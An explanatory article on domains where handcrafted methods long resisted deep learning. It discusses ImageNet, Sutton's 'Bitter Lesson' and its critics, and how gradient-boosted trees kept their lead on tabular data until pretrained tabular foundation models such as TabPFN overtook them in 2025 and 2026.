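# Domains where handcrafted methods resisted displacement by deep learning

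## What it means for a handcrafted method to resist deep learning

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers, learning the numerical parameters of every layer from data. Since 2012 it has replaced older techniques in image recognition, speech recognition and most work on language. Many of those techniques were handcrafted methods, meaning that people designed their features, model or procedure from knowledge of the domain rather than having a neural network learn them.

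Handcrafted methods resisted displacement for a decade or more in several fields, including prediction from tabular data, 3D reconstruction from photographs, camera tracking, robot motion planning and control, logical formula solving, and software verification. Some of these methods lost ground in 2025 and 2026, so any account of their resistance needs a date. A method is displaced when another replaces it as the default choice. This can be judged by accuracy, by use in deployed systems, or by the value of the expertise behind the method, and these criteria often lead to different conclusions.

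### What the network learned in 2012

The usual example of displacement is the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then had to sort new photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if the right one was missing from the five. (A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and they did not want to punish a program for naming the apple first.)

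The strongest entries of 2010 and 2011 worked in stages. First, a hand-designed procedure such as SIFT, which David Lowe invented in 1999, described small patches of the picture by the directions in which brightness changed across them. A second procedure pooled these descriptions into one long list of numbers for the whole picture. A fairly simple classifier then learned from the labels which lists went with which category. Engineers had chosen what to record about a picture, and training on the labels set only how much weight each recorded item got.

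In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered the ImageNet competition with a network whose input was the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters at every position in the picture. It learned these filters from data instead of having them designed by hand. Training adjusted them together with the later layers to reduce the classification error, so a single process produced both the description of the picture and the rule for classifying it.

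In the 2012 ImageNet challenge, AlexNet had an error of 16.4% and the runner-up, built on hand-designed descriptors, had 26.2%, according to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The winning errors had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. If the years are roughly comparable, the best handcrafted entry of 2012 was no better than the best of 2011, so handcrafted methods had stopped improving at about the time deep learning arrived.

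Researchers switched to deep learning quickly. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that AlexNet was the only deep learning entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest. By 2013, the vast majority of teams used convolutional networks. The winning classification error fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% that a trained person achieves. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts it at 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification track. But a University of Amsterdam team relied mainly on hand-designed colour descriptors to win the detection task added in 2013, in which programs had to find every object in a picture and draw a box around it. The team used a convolutional network only to rescore the detections.

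### "The Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew a general thesis from episodes like this one. In his account, researchers build their own knowledge of a domain into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first, but later the gains level off and the built-in knowledge starts to obstruct progress. The breakthrough then comes from a general method that uses far more computation. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling price of computing. Researchers who treat the available computing power as fixed have little to work with except human knowledge, but that power grows enormously over a period slightly longer than a typical project. They could in principle pursue both approaches, but Sutton argues that time spent on one is taken from the other and that knowledge-heavy designs tend to be awkward to scale.

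His evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode chess understanding. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the shape of the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, he says, researchers have discarded edges and SIFT features.

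The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* with six objections, which amount to two. The first is that human work had shifted rather than disappeared. People designed convolutional networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in an image. They also choose the architecture and training regime, and assemble and label the data. The second objection concerns the resources required. Large training runs already needed more than university departments had, chips were improving more slowly, and the computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20. Brooks wanted to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

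The relocation argument is correct, but it gives little comfort to the people whose knowledge a network has replaced. Someone else's good convolution did not make ten years spent refining edge detectors useful again. Brooks later granted much of this in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), where he wrote that leaving as much as possible to learning had been critical in speech and image labelling, and that this had meant dropping explicit models of phonemes, boundaries and shading. He still held that the successes depended on engineered front ends. Speech systems, for example, commonly cut the sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands before any learning begins. The two men therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. Both accept that learning replaced detailed models of the domain, but they differ over whether the structure that remained should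 count as human knowledge.

The argument that deep learning requires too many resources has a mixed record. High resource use did not stop large language models, which Brooks in 2025 listed among the great successes of learning, while still complaining about how much energy and how many servers they need. The argument still holds for a small robot running on a battery, and several of the cases below depend on similar limits.

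Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert outsider, found other weak points in Sutton's argument. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine, examined some 200 million positions a second, but it judged them with about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert chess knowledge. One feature, the value of a rook on a file partly blocked by a pawn of its own side, was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Sutton's leading example of computation beating knowledge thus contained a good deal of knowledge. AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess from the rules alone, does fit Sutton's thesis. But Nielsen, who says he is only guessing, thinks the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. More generally, he objects that "ultimately" in Sutton's claim could mean five years or a hundred, a difference that matters greatly to anyone deciding what to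 study or build.

Readers have also interpreted the essay differently. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) distinguishes a soft reading, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation, from a hard one, that scale is all anyone needs. Brooks's list of designed parts already counts against the hard reading. Long-lived handcrafted methods bear directly on the soft reading, because it is a claim about a track record. Even language models, the central case of recent years, are disputed as an example of the essay's lesson. When Dwarkesh Patel raised them in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview of September 2025, Sutton answered that they use massive computation but also a lot of human knowledge, which comes from the text they are trained on. He expects systems that learn from their own experience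 to overtake them.

### Search counts as well as learning

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton names two methods that scale with computation: learning, which includes deep learning, and search, in which a program tries many possibilities and keeps the ones that succeed. People who cite the essay in favour of neural networks often leave out search.

The omission matters for SAT solvers and many robot planners, which work mainly by searching. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. When such a program outperforms a neural network, deep learning has failed to displace it, but the result is consistent with Sutton's thesis because a general method that exploits computation has won. The result would count against his thesis only if the advantage came from knowledge that people put into the program, such as a rule for which possibility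 to try first, and persisted as computers got faster. Sutton made a related distinction in the Patel interview. He said that the empirical world has to be learned, whereas working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is more computational, closer to "standard planning".

Geometry is a more direct test of Sutton's argument. Sutton lists simple ways of thinking about space, objects and symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, and the classical methods for reconstructing a scene or tracking a camera consist mostly of a theory of space. If those methods last, they will be serious evidence against his essay, but if deep learning is just slow to replace them, the question is the one Nielsen raised about timing.

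### Three things "still winning" can mean

A defender of a handcrafted method may claim that it is still the most accurate, that it is still what people deploy, or that the knowledge behind it is still worth having. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as if it settled the others, but one can be true when the others are false.

Suppose a water company finds leaks with a program that hydraulic engineers wrote. The program calculates the expected pressure at each sensor and raises an alarm when a reading falls below it. A start-up trains a neural network on pressure records, and in a trial the network finds 90 of 100 leaks, while the program finds 80. The program has lost on accuracy, but the company keeps it in deployment because it runs on the cheap controllers already bolted to the pumps and its output shows the repair crew which pipe to dig up and why.

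Suppose the start-up had very few recorded leaks to learn from, and made most of its training data by simulating burst pipes with the engineers' own equations. Knowledge of hydraulics would then be as valuable as before, partly because the product that beat the program depends on it. If the start-up instead had records from a thousand towns, it would need no simulations, and that knowledge would lose much of its value even while the old program kept running at the pumps.

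Each claim needs its own evidence. Benchmarks measure accuracy, but only on their own data. Deployment can be judged by what companies ship and what engineers install. It lags behind accuracy, sometimes for good reasons (cost, speed, the need for an explanation) and sometimes out of habit. The value of expertise is the hardest to observe. A fair test is whether people who have the knowledge still build better systems than people who lack it, whatever methods those systems use.

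SIFT is a real example of the same separation. In classifying photographs, deep learning overtook it in accuracy in 2012 and replaced it in use within about two years, so Sutton's "discarded" is accurate there. But engineers also used SIFT to match the same physical point across different photographs, a step in building 3D models, and it lasted far longer in that job.

### Two complications

The word "handcrafted" fits some of these methods only loosely. Gradient-boosted trees, long the favourite for tables, add small decision trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees are therefore learned, not designed by hand. People design the features, such as a column that divides a borrower's debt by income, and they choose from experience a type of model that suits tables. The losing ImageNet entries of 2012 had much the same make-up, with a learned classifier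 on top of features that people had designed. The contest on tables is thus between two kinds of machine learning, and a win for the trees is weaker evidence for the value of human knowledge than a win for, say, geometry would be.

The other complication is that many surviving handcrafted methods are now part of hybrid systems, which combine them with learned components, as the Amsterdam detector of 2013 did. The first commenter on Brooks's 2019 post predicted that the best systems would always be mixtures, since engineers would find ways to encode some constraints and would have to leave others to training examples. Hybrids make it easy for both camps to claim the same success. Settling those claims requires asking which components a network took over, which handcrafted ones people kept, and how much worse the system gets without each one. In a camera tracker that finds its points with a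 network and computes its position with classical geometry, deep learning has displaced handcrafted methods in the first task but not the second.

### How the cases were chosen

The domains in the following sections were chosen because a handcrafted method was still the default in each, or close to it, about ten years after 2012. They are useful for seeing how resistance works but, taken alone, are poor evidence about what causes it. Sutton's four examples have the opposite bias, since he chose domains in which built-in knowledge lost. Nielsen points out that Sutton left out operating systems and pocket calculators, which nobody builds with deep learning, and the factoring of large integers, where better algorithms based on human understanding have achieved far more than faster chips.

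An explanation of why handcrafted methods lasted in some domains must also account for the domains where deep learning displaced them. Traits that the durable domains share may not be the reason they lasted. Suppose they all had exact rules and an easy way to check an answer. Go also has exact rules, and a program can easily tell who has won, yet by Sutton's account the effort to encode human understanding of the game proved irrelevant or worse. Exact rules therefore cannot be sufficient by themselves, at least for the kind of knowledge Go experts had. This need to account for both outcomes is why weather forecasting serves later as a test, and the same caution applies to any argument that extends the bitter lesson to AI safety research.

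The date of a list also biases it. A list of surviving handcrafted methods made in 2022 would have included some that a list made in late 2026 would have to qualify or drop, so the earlier list would have made resistance look more permanent than it was. A method that held out for twelve years before losing still resisted, and twelve years is long enough to make learning it worthwhile.

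## Why gradient-boosted trees beat neural networks on tables until 2024

Tabular data come in rows and columns. A bank's table might have one row per borrower, with columns for age, income, occupation and missed payments. The task is to predict another column, such as whether the borrower will default. From about 2015 until the end of 2024, most people who needed such predictions tried gradient-boosted trees first.

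### How boosting works

A decision tree sorts rows by a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single column, such as whether income exceeds 30,000. It gives the same prediction for all rows that end up in the same final group, called a leaf. To build a tree that predicts a number, a program tries every column and threshold, keeps the test that most reduces the squared error, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. Each leaf's prediction is the average target value of its training rows. As income rises, the prediction therefore stays flat between thresholds and jumps at each one.

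One small tree predicts poorly, but a sum of many can predict very well. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, described a general way to build such a sum. The program starts from a constant prediction F₀, usually the mean of the targets. In each round t it computes the residuals, meaning the true values minus the current predictions, and fits a small tree hₜ to them. It then updates the prediction:

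Fₜ(x) = Fₜ₋₁(x) + η · hₜ(x)

The learning rate η, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the new tree to add. The word "gradient" refers to the residuals. If the loss is half the squared error, the residual is exactly the direction in which changing a prediction reduces the loss fastest, so each tree is an approximate step of gradient descent. For other losses, such as those used for yes-or-no outcomes, the program fits the tree to the corresponding slope.

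A four-row example shows the procedure. Let x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and y = 1, 1, 3, 5. Each tree makes only one split, and the learning rate is 0.5. The table lists the predictions.

| x | y | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Total squared error | | 11 | 4.25 | 1.19 |

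The mean is 2.5, so the first residuals are −1.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5. A split between 2 and 3 fits them best, with an average of −1.5 on the left and 1.5 on the right. The program adds half of each average to the predictions, which moves them to 1.75 and 3.25. The new residuals are −0.75, −0.75, −0.25 and 1.75. Most of the remaining error is in the last row, so the best split moves to between 3 and 4. The averages are now about −0.58 and 1.75, and the program again adds half of each.

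With a learning rate of 1, the error would have fallen faster, from 11 to 2 to about 0.67. But the aim is to predict new rows, and a tree fitted to a few rows partly reflects chance. In *XGBoost*, Chen and Guestrin (2016) explain that a lower rate reduces each tree's influence and leaves room for later trees to improve the model. The drawback is that the program needs more trees.

### What XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost added

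Three free software libraries made boosting the standard tool. Chen and Guestrin's XGBoost added a penalty for complexity, made up of a fixed penalty γ for each leaf and a penalty for large leaf values, whose strength is λ. With half the squared error as the loss, a leaf's value becomes the sum of its residuals divided by n + λ, where n is the number of rows in the leaf. In the example, λ = 1 would give the right-hand leaf of the first tree a value of 3/(2 + 1) = 1 instead of 1.5. The penalty shrinks values most in leaves with few rows, where an average is least reliable.

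XGBoost also handles missing values without preparation. At each test, the program tries sending rows with a missing value left and then right, and keeps whichever direction works better. Its developers reported that the library ran more than ten times faster than popular alternatives on a single machine.

LightGBM reduced the time spent scanning every row for every possible threshold. It left out many of the rows with small gradients, which the current model already predicts fairly well, and bundled columns that are rarely non-zero in the same row. In *LightGBM*, Ke, Meng and colleagues (2017) reported training up to 20 times faster than conventional boosting at almost the same accuracy.

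CatBoost, from the Russian company Yandex, dealt with columns such as city or user ID, whose values have no natural order. A common method replaces each city with the average outcome of its training rows, such as the local default rate. In *CatBoost*, Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017) pointed out that each row's own outcome leaks into that average. Suppose every row has a different customer number and the outcome is a coin toss. Each customer's average is then just that customer's outcome, so one split classifies the training rows perfectly, but the model is right only half the time on new customers. To address this leak, CatBoost puts the training rows in a random order and computes each row's average only from the rows before it.

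The same leak affects boosting itself, because the residual for a row comes from a model already fitted to that row. CatBoost uses a similar ordering to address this. Prokhorenkova and colleagues proved that, in a simple case with two columns, the bias from the leak is proportional to 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of rows, so the remedy should matter most on small tables.

### The columns people designed

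Feature engineering, the creation of new columns such as the ratio of debt to income, can reduce the number of splits a tree needs. Suppose borrowers tend to default when debt exceeds 40% of income. A tree with only the two separate columns must approximate this sloping boundary with a staircase of many splits, but a tree that also has the ratio needs only one. Taking the logarithm of income gives a tree almost nothing new, because splits depend only on the order of the values in a column. The most useful new columns were therefore ratios, counts, averages over time and other combinations that someone who knew the business might think of.

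Competition results show how widely people used boosting, but they are weaker evidence of what these columns contributed. Chen and Guestrin counted 29 winning solutions published in 2015 on the blog of Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests. XGBoost appeared in 17 and deep neural networks in 11. Eight of the solutions used XGBoost as their only model. All of the top ten teams in that year's KDD Cup, another well-known contest, also used XGBoost. Chen and Guestrin acknowledge that feature engineering and domain-specific analysis played an important role in the Kaggle wins, though they do not measure it. Anyone could download XGBoost, so it alone cannot explain why one team that used it beat another.

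The clearest example in industry is advertising, where companies predict whether a user will click on an ad. Important columns include the user, the region, the ad and the publisher, and Prokhorenkova and colleagues describe replacing such categories with past averages as widespread practice. Engineers once built these columns themselves, but CatBoost now computes a safer version automatically, so people can benefit from some of the craft without having the skill.

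### Testing the networks on other people's data

By 2021, several research groups had published neural networks for tables and claimed that these networks beat boosted trees. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2021), in *Tabular Data*, tested four of them against XGBoost on 11 datasets with between 7,000 and about a million rows. Nine datasets came from the papers that introduced three of the networks, three from each paper, and none of those papers had used the other two datasets. Every model got 1,000 steps of automatic search for good hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate or number of layers) that are not learned during training.

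The networks did best on the datasets from their own papers. TabNet, for instance, had a lower error than XGBoost on all three of its own datasets but on only one of the other eight. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon measured how far each model fell behind the best result on each dataset, leaving out the datasets from that model's own paper. On average, XGBoost was 3.34% behind and the networks were 7.6% to 14.2% behind.

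They suggested that researchers may have reported results on the datasets where their network happened to do well, or may have tuned it harder on those datasets. Faulty copies of the networks were an unlikely cause, since the original results could be reproduced.

Averaging the predictions of XGBoost and all four networks gave the study's best result, 2.32% behind, whereas combining XGBoost with other classical models gave 3.15%. The networks had evidently picked up some patterns that the trees missed. But the study used only 11 datasets, and a different selection could have changed the percentages considerably.

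Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, built a larger benchmark of 45 datasets. They decided in advance to exclude time series, tables whose columns all measured the same kind of thing, and tables on which a simple linear model did nearly as well as the better models. They limited training to 10,000 rows and compared three kinds of tree ensemble with four networks, trying about 400 random hyperparameter settings per model on each dataset. The trees were ahead at every search budget, and the gap remained wide even after hundreds of trials. The gap was narrower but still present on tables with only numerical columns, so categorical columns were not the networks' main weakness.

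Grinsztajn and colleagues' choice of datasets arguably favoured networks in some ways and trees in others. They removed missing values and balanced the classes, eliminating problems that trees handle well. They also excluded datasets drawn from games such as chess and poker, where fixed rules determine the answer from the columns. Arlind Kadra and colleagues had reported in 2021 that a plain network could compete with XGBoost after half an hour of tuning, provided the search covered a mixture of 13 regularisation techniques (methods that discourage a model from fitting noise). Grinsztajn and colleagues accepted that their search might have missed such gains, but replied that the game datasets accounted for much of Kadra's result.

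### Three causes and their experiments

Grinsztajn and colleagues also investigated why the trees did better. They altered the datasets and checked whether the gap between trees and networks grew or shrank. These tests used only numerical columns and classification tasks.

One proposed cause is that the relationship between columns and target is often irregular, with sudden jumps that networks tend to smooth over. To test this, Grinsztajn and colleagues blurred the training labels by replacing each one with a weighted average of the labels of similar rows. Slight blurring clearly reduced the accuracy of the trees but barely affected the networks, which suggests that only the trees had been using fine detail. In one dataset on electricity prices, a tree ensemble picked up irregular patterns by date and reached 85% accuracy from two columns, while a network with default settings missed them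 and reached 80%. The blurring experiment used only the five most important columns of each dataset, and it does not show that networks cannot learn such patterns. The researchers thought that careful training might make it possible.

Another cause is that tables contain many uninformative columns. Removing the least important half of the columns hardly changed the accuracy of boosted trees, but it narrowed the gap between them and a ResNet, which here is a plain network with shortcut connections between layers. When the researchers added columns of random noise, the gap widened. A tree can avoid splitting on a useless column, but a plain network takes weighted sums of all its inputs and has to learn from the data which weights should be near zero.

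The last cause is that each column is meaningful by itself. The researchers tested this by rotating the data, which replaces the columns with mixtures of them. A rotation might, for example, replace age and income with their sum and their difference. This loses no information because it is reversible, but a threshold on "age plus income" rarely means much. The ResNet's accuracy stayed the same, because its first layer mixes the columns anyway. The trees' accuracy fell sharply, to below that of the networks.

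The rotation result is the most convincing of the three because rotating the data reversed the ranking without removing any information. It also helps explain why uninformative columns cause trouble. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that if rotating the data doesn't change a learning method's results, the number of examples it needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Such a method has to learn which directions in the data matter, whereas a tree starts with the columns as given.

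A table has separate columns for age and income because somebody decided they were worth recording separately. The trees' advantage seems to depend partly on how people designed the table, so domain knowledge contributed even where nobody engineered extra features.

### How much the choice of model mattered

*When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale et al., 2023) argued that researchers had overemphasized the contest between neural networks and boosted trees. The study compared 19 algorithms on 176 classification datasets, with 32 to just over a million rows, and tried up to 30 hyperparameter settings for each algorithm.

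On the 98 datasets where nearly all the algorithms ran, CatBoost had the best average rank for accuracy, 5.50 out of 19. XGBoost averaged 6.87 and the ResNet 7.65, while LightGBM, at 8.46, ranked behind four of the networks. TabPFN, a pretrained network, came close to CatBoost using at most 3,000 training rows per dataset. Almost every algorithm came first on at least one dataset and last on another. On about a third of the 176 datasets, trying 30 settings of CatBoost improved the result more than choosing correctly between a boosted tree and a network with default settings.

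The size of the trees' lead depends on how small a difference counts. McElfresh and colleagues put accuracy on a scale from the worst model to the best. Trees, networks and simple baselines such as logistic regression came within 1% of the top on fairly similar numbers of datasets, with trees somewhat ahead. At a margin of 0.01%, boosted trees were the only family to qualify on most datasets. Differences this small could decide a competition, but many companies would not notice them.

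In the same study, boosted trees had the advantage over neural networks when columns were skewed or contained extreme values, which fits the earlier finding about irregular data. They also did relatively better on large datasets, and XGBoost came first on the seven largest.

Grinsztajn and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the gap between trees and networks usually shrank when they raised the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 rows. Both results can be true, because Grinsztajn and colleagues added rows to the same tables, while McElfresh and colleagues compared different tables, and the large ones may have differed in other ways too. The time limits in the later study may also have hurt the slower networks most on large tables. Neither result is enough to predict which method would have done better on a table with ten million rows.

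### Better networks in 2024

Shwartz-Ziv and Armon had suggested that XGBoost might owe part of its lead to default settings based on experience with more datasets, and that someone might find equally good defaults for neural networks. Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart tested this idea in *Better by Default* (2024). They improved the multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network, and called the result RealMLP. They then used 118 datasets to choose default settings for RealMLP and for boosted trees, and evaluated both on 90 other datasets and on the 2022 benchmark, which Grinsztajn had helped create and which they described as favorable to boosted trees.

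On tables of 1,000 to 500,000 rows, RealMLP was competitive with boosted trees and offered a better balance of accuracy and training time than other networks. Using it together with boosted trees gave excellent results without tuning for each dataset. Part of the networks' earlier deficit had therefore come from design and settings that could be improved, rather than from a fixed limit.

*TabM* (2024) adopted another strength of boosted trees by combining many predictors. Training dozens of separate networks takes a lot of compute, so TabM trains them as one model in which they share most of their weights, then averages their predictions. Grinsztajn and colleagues had noted that the best methods for tables were ensembles of trees, and had guessed that the trees mattered more than the ensembling. TabM narrowed the gap further with an ensemble that used no trees.

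Claims of this kind had a poor record. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025), a survey, notes that the advantages of deep methods sometimes shrink as researchers add more datasets. RealMLP was tested on a separate set of datasets, which was a better safeguard than the early papers had offered. Even so, companies had little reason to replace a working system with a network that only matched boosted trees. The survey lists fast training, tolerance of missing values and easier explanation among the trees' advantages, and at the end of 2024 these often mattered more than any remaining difference in accuracy.

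## How pretrained models overtook boosted trees in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, neural networks trained separately on each table had roughly caught up with boosted trees. Over the next two years, tabular foundation models overtook the trees. Developers pretrain these networks once on a huge number of other tables. The user then supplies a table with some labels missing, and the network fills them in without training on that table.

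### How TabPFN makes a prediction

The approach began with TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues presented in 2023 and now develop at the company Prior Labs. TabPFN trains on artificial tables made by a program called the generator. The generator first draws a random causal model, consisting of variables, arrows showing which ones influence which, and a random formula for each. To make a row, it picks random values for the variables that nothing else influences and calculates the others from them, adding noise. It then keeps some of the variables as columns and chooses one as the target.

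The network receives the table with the targets of some rows hidden and predicts them. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the error, and the generator then produces a new table from a new causal model. The first TabPFN was trained on millions of these tables, and Google's TabFM, released in June 2026, on hundreds of millions, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026).

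Because each table follows a different rule, memorising rules doesn't help. The network has to learn a general procedure for working out which rules fit the labelled rows and what they imply for the others. Ideally this procedure is Bayesian inference. If D is the set of labelled rows and m is a causal model that the generator could have drawn, the best prediction of the target y for a row x is

p(y | x, D) = Σₘ p(y | x, m) · p(m | D)

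Each causal model's prediction counts in proportion to how probable that model is, given the labelled rows.

Suppose the generator made only two kinds of table, equally often. Both have columns A and B filled by coin tosses, but the target matches A in 90% of rows in the first kind and matches B in 90% of rows in the second. With no labelled rows, the best prediction for a row with A = 1 and B = 0 is a 50% chance that the target is 1. One labelled row in which A and B differ and the target matches A makes the first kind of table nine times as probable as the second, which raises the chance to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A second such row raises it to 89%.

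A realistic generator can draw too many causal models to add up in this way. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a network that approximates the answer in one pass. The network first processes each column to capture how its values are distributed, then compresses each row into a single list of numbers, and then compares each unlabelled row with the labelled ones. The predicted probability of a class is a weighted average over the labelled rows, Σₙ αₙyₙ, where yₙ is 1 if row n belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. The weights αₙ are largest for the rows that the network treats as most similar to the unlabelled row, and pretraining determines what counts as similar.

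Pretraining on millions of tables probably reduces the trouble with uninformative columns that Grinsztajn and colleagues found in neural networks in 2022.

### Artificial tables and the people who design them

Good training tables are scarce. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,128 datasets for a new benchmark and kept 142. Most of the rejected datasets were duplicates, did not represent a real application, or had not been published for prediction. Developers pretrain on curated collections, tables gathered in bulk from the web, or synthetic tables (Davies, Silva Filho and Ajmeri, 2026, *Mind the Gap?*). Synthetic tables are the only kind in unlimited supply. They also have complete labels and cannot contain rows from a benchmark's test set.

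The shortage of data thus became a design problem, because people decide which causal structures, formulas and kinds of noise the generator can draw. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes adjusting the generator for the September 2026 release to produce more realistic tables with many columns, with categorical columns that take many values, and with test rows from groups absent from the training rows. Earlier models had done badly on such tables in Purucker's benchmark. The generator for another model, Mitra, included ensembles of decision trees.

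Designers also built some of the trees' strengths into the networks. TabPFN-3.5 receives each value's rank within its column as well as the value itself. Like a tree's splits, ranks depend only on the order of the values. On tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3 first fits a small tree model and uses it to select columns.

All this is expertise about tables in general. The generator doesn't include a banker's idea of dividing debt by income, though adding that ratio as a column may still help. Purucker and colleagues engineered features for some datasets, in some cases following the top competition solutions, before they compared any models. Their results therefore give little evidence of how well a foundation model would do without that help.

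### From a thousand rows to a million

Most companies had little practical use for the first TabPFN because it accepted so few rows. The table shows the limits that Prior Labs gives for each release.

| Release | Date | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
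| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

Version 2 of TabPFN was the first foundation model to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks, according to Prior Labs. It kept a separate representation of every cell, so the work of comparing rows grew with the number of columns times the square of the number of rows. TabPFN-3 compresses each row before comparing it with others, so the number of columns no longer multiplies that work. This approach came from TabICL, a rival model from the French research institute INRIA. The work of comparing rows still grows with the square of their number, so on very large tables ten times as many rows means about a hundred times as much comparison.

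Two of the researchers who had documented the lead of boosted trees later helped end it. Léo Grinsztajn, first author of the 2022 benchmark, is also first author of the TabPFN-3 report. Gaël Varoquaux, his co-author on the benchmark, worked on TabICLv2, the 2026 successor to TabICL.

### TabArena, where the trees lost their lead

TabArena, a public leaderboard, opened in 2025 with 51 datasets, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. Boosted trees were still strong contenders at launch. Ordinary neural networks had caught up when given enough time for tuning and for averaging several versions, and foundation models excelled on the smaller datasets.

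The ranking uses Elo ratings, borrowed from chess. A model 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons, and one 400 points above should win about 91%. By September 2026, every entry in the top ten was either a foundation model with default settings or an automated system that tunes and combines models. These are some of the ratings in Prior Labs' report, with times in seconds per 1,000 rows:

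| Model | Elo | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| TabFM | 1780 | 17.1 | 7.00 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 1.3 | 0.38 |
| TabICLv2 | 1565 | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| RealMLP, tuned and averaged | 1474 | 2,951 | 11.97 |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | 1404 | 417 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost, tuned and averaged | 1394 | 1,346 | 0.34 |
| CatBoost, default | 1355 | 5.9 | 0.02 |

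The Elo gap between TabPFN-3.5 and the best boosted trees implies that TabPFN-3.5 wins about 93% of the time. Elo ignores the size of each win, but the margins were not trivial. Switching to the best method for each dataset would have cut error by an average of 16.4% for tuned LightGBM and 7.0% for TabPFN-3.5.

The newest models also overcame an earlier weakness on large datasets. On the 15 largest TabArena datasets, which have 10,000 to 100,000 training rows, TabPFN-2.6 scored 91 points above the best version of CatBoost, while TabPFN-3.5 scored 693 points above it.

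Prior Labs ran these tests on its own model, and earlier networks had tended to do best when their own developers ran the tests. The company also has close ties to the leaderboard. Three of the four TabArena maintainers named in *Beyond IID* are listed as contributors to TabPFN-3.5, and the fourth, David Holzmüller, co-wrote TabICLv2 and RealMLP. But the basic result does not depend on one company's product, since TabICLv2 and TabFM, which come from other groups, also rank above every boosted tree in the table.

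*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets for predicting default, and 27 methods on seven datasets for predicting how much a lender loses when a borrower defaults. The pretrained models TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 had the best average results without tuning. Their advantage was largest on small samples and where defaults were rare.

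### BeyondArena and the harder tables

TabArena mostly contains IID data, where training and test rows are drawn independently from the same distribution. Many users face harder problems, such as a hospital applying a model built on other hospitals' patients, or a bank predicting next year's defaults from past ones. BeyondArena, Purucker and colleagues' benchmark of 142 datasets, includes both kinds of problem. It splits grouped data so that all rows from one group, such as a hospital, go to either training or testing, and it splits temporal data so that the test rows come later than the training rows.

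BeyondArena also has more datasets with over 100,000 rows, 27 compared with two in TabArena, according to *TabAbax* (2026), the technical report on another foundation model.

The June 2026 abstract of *Beyond IID* reported that trees and conventional neural networks still dominated on "non-IID, large, and high-dimensional datasets". In the November version, Purucker and colleagues narrowed this claim to grouped or large data, leaving out temporal data and tables with many columns. They described open-source foundation models as competitive or better on datasets of up to 100,000 rows.

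Both abstracts refer to 11 models and 142 datasets, so the change probably owes more to the analysis than to better models. The earlier analysis had not separated the effect of large size from the effects of other traits. Of the temporal datasets, 57% had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest. Two of the three foundation models did not run on tables that large, and the researchers had filled in the missing results with those of a random forest, an older kind of tree ensemble, at default settings. When they analysed size, task type and column type together, only grouped data and having more than 100,000 training rows significantly worsened the foundation models' rank. Categorical columns with many values, once a reason to choose CatBoost, had no significant effect of their own.

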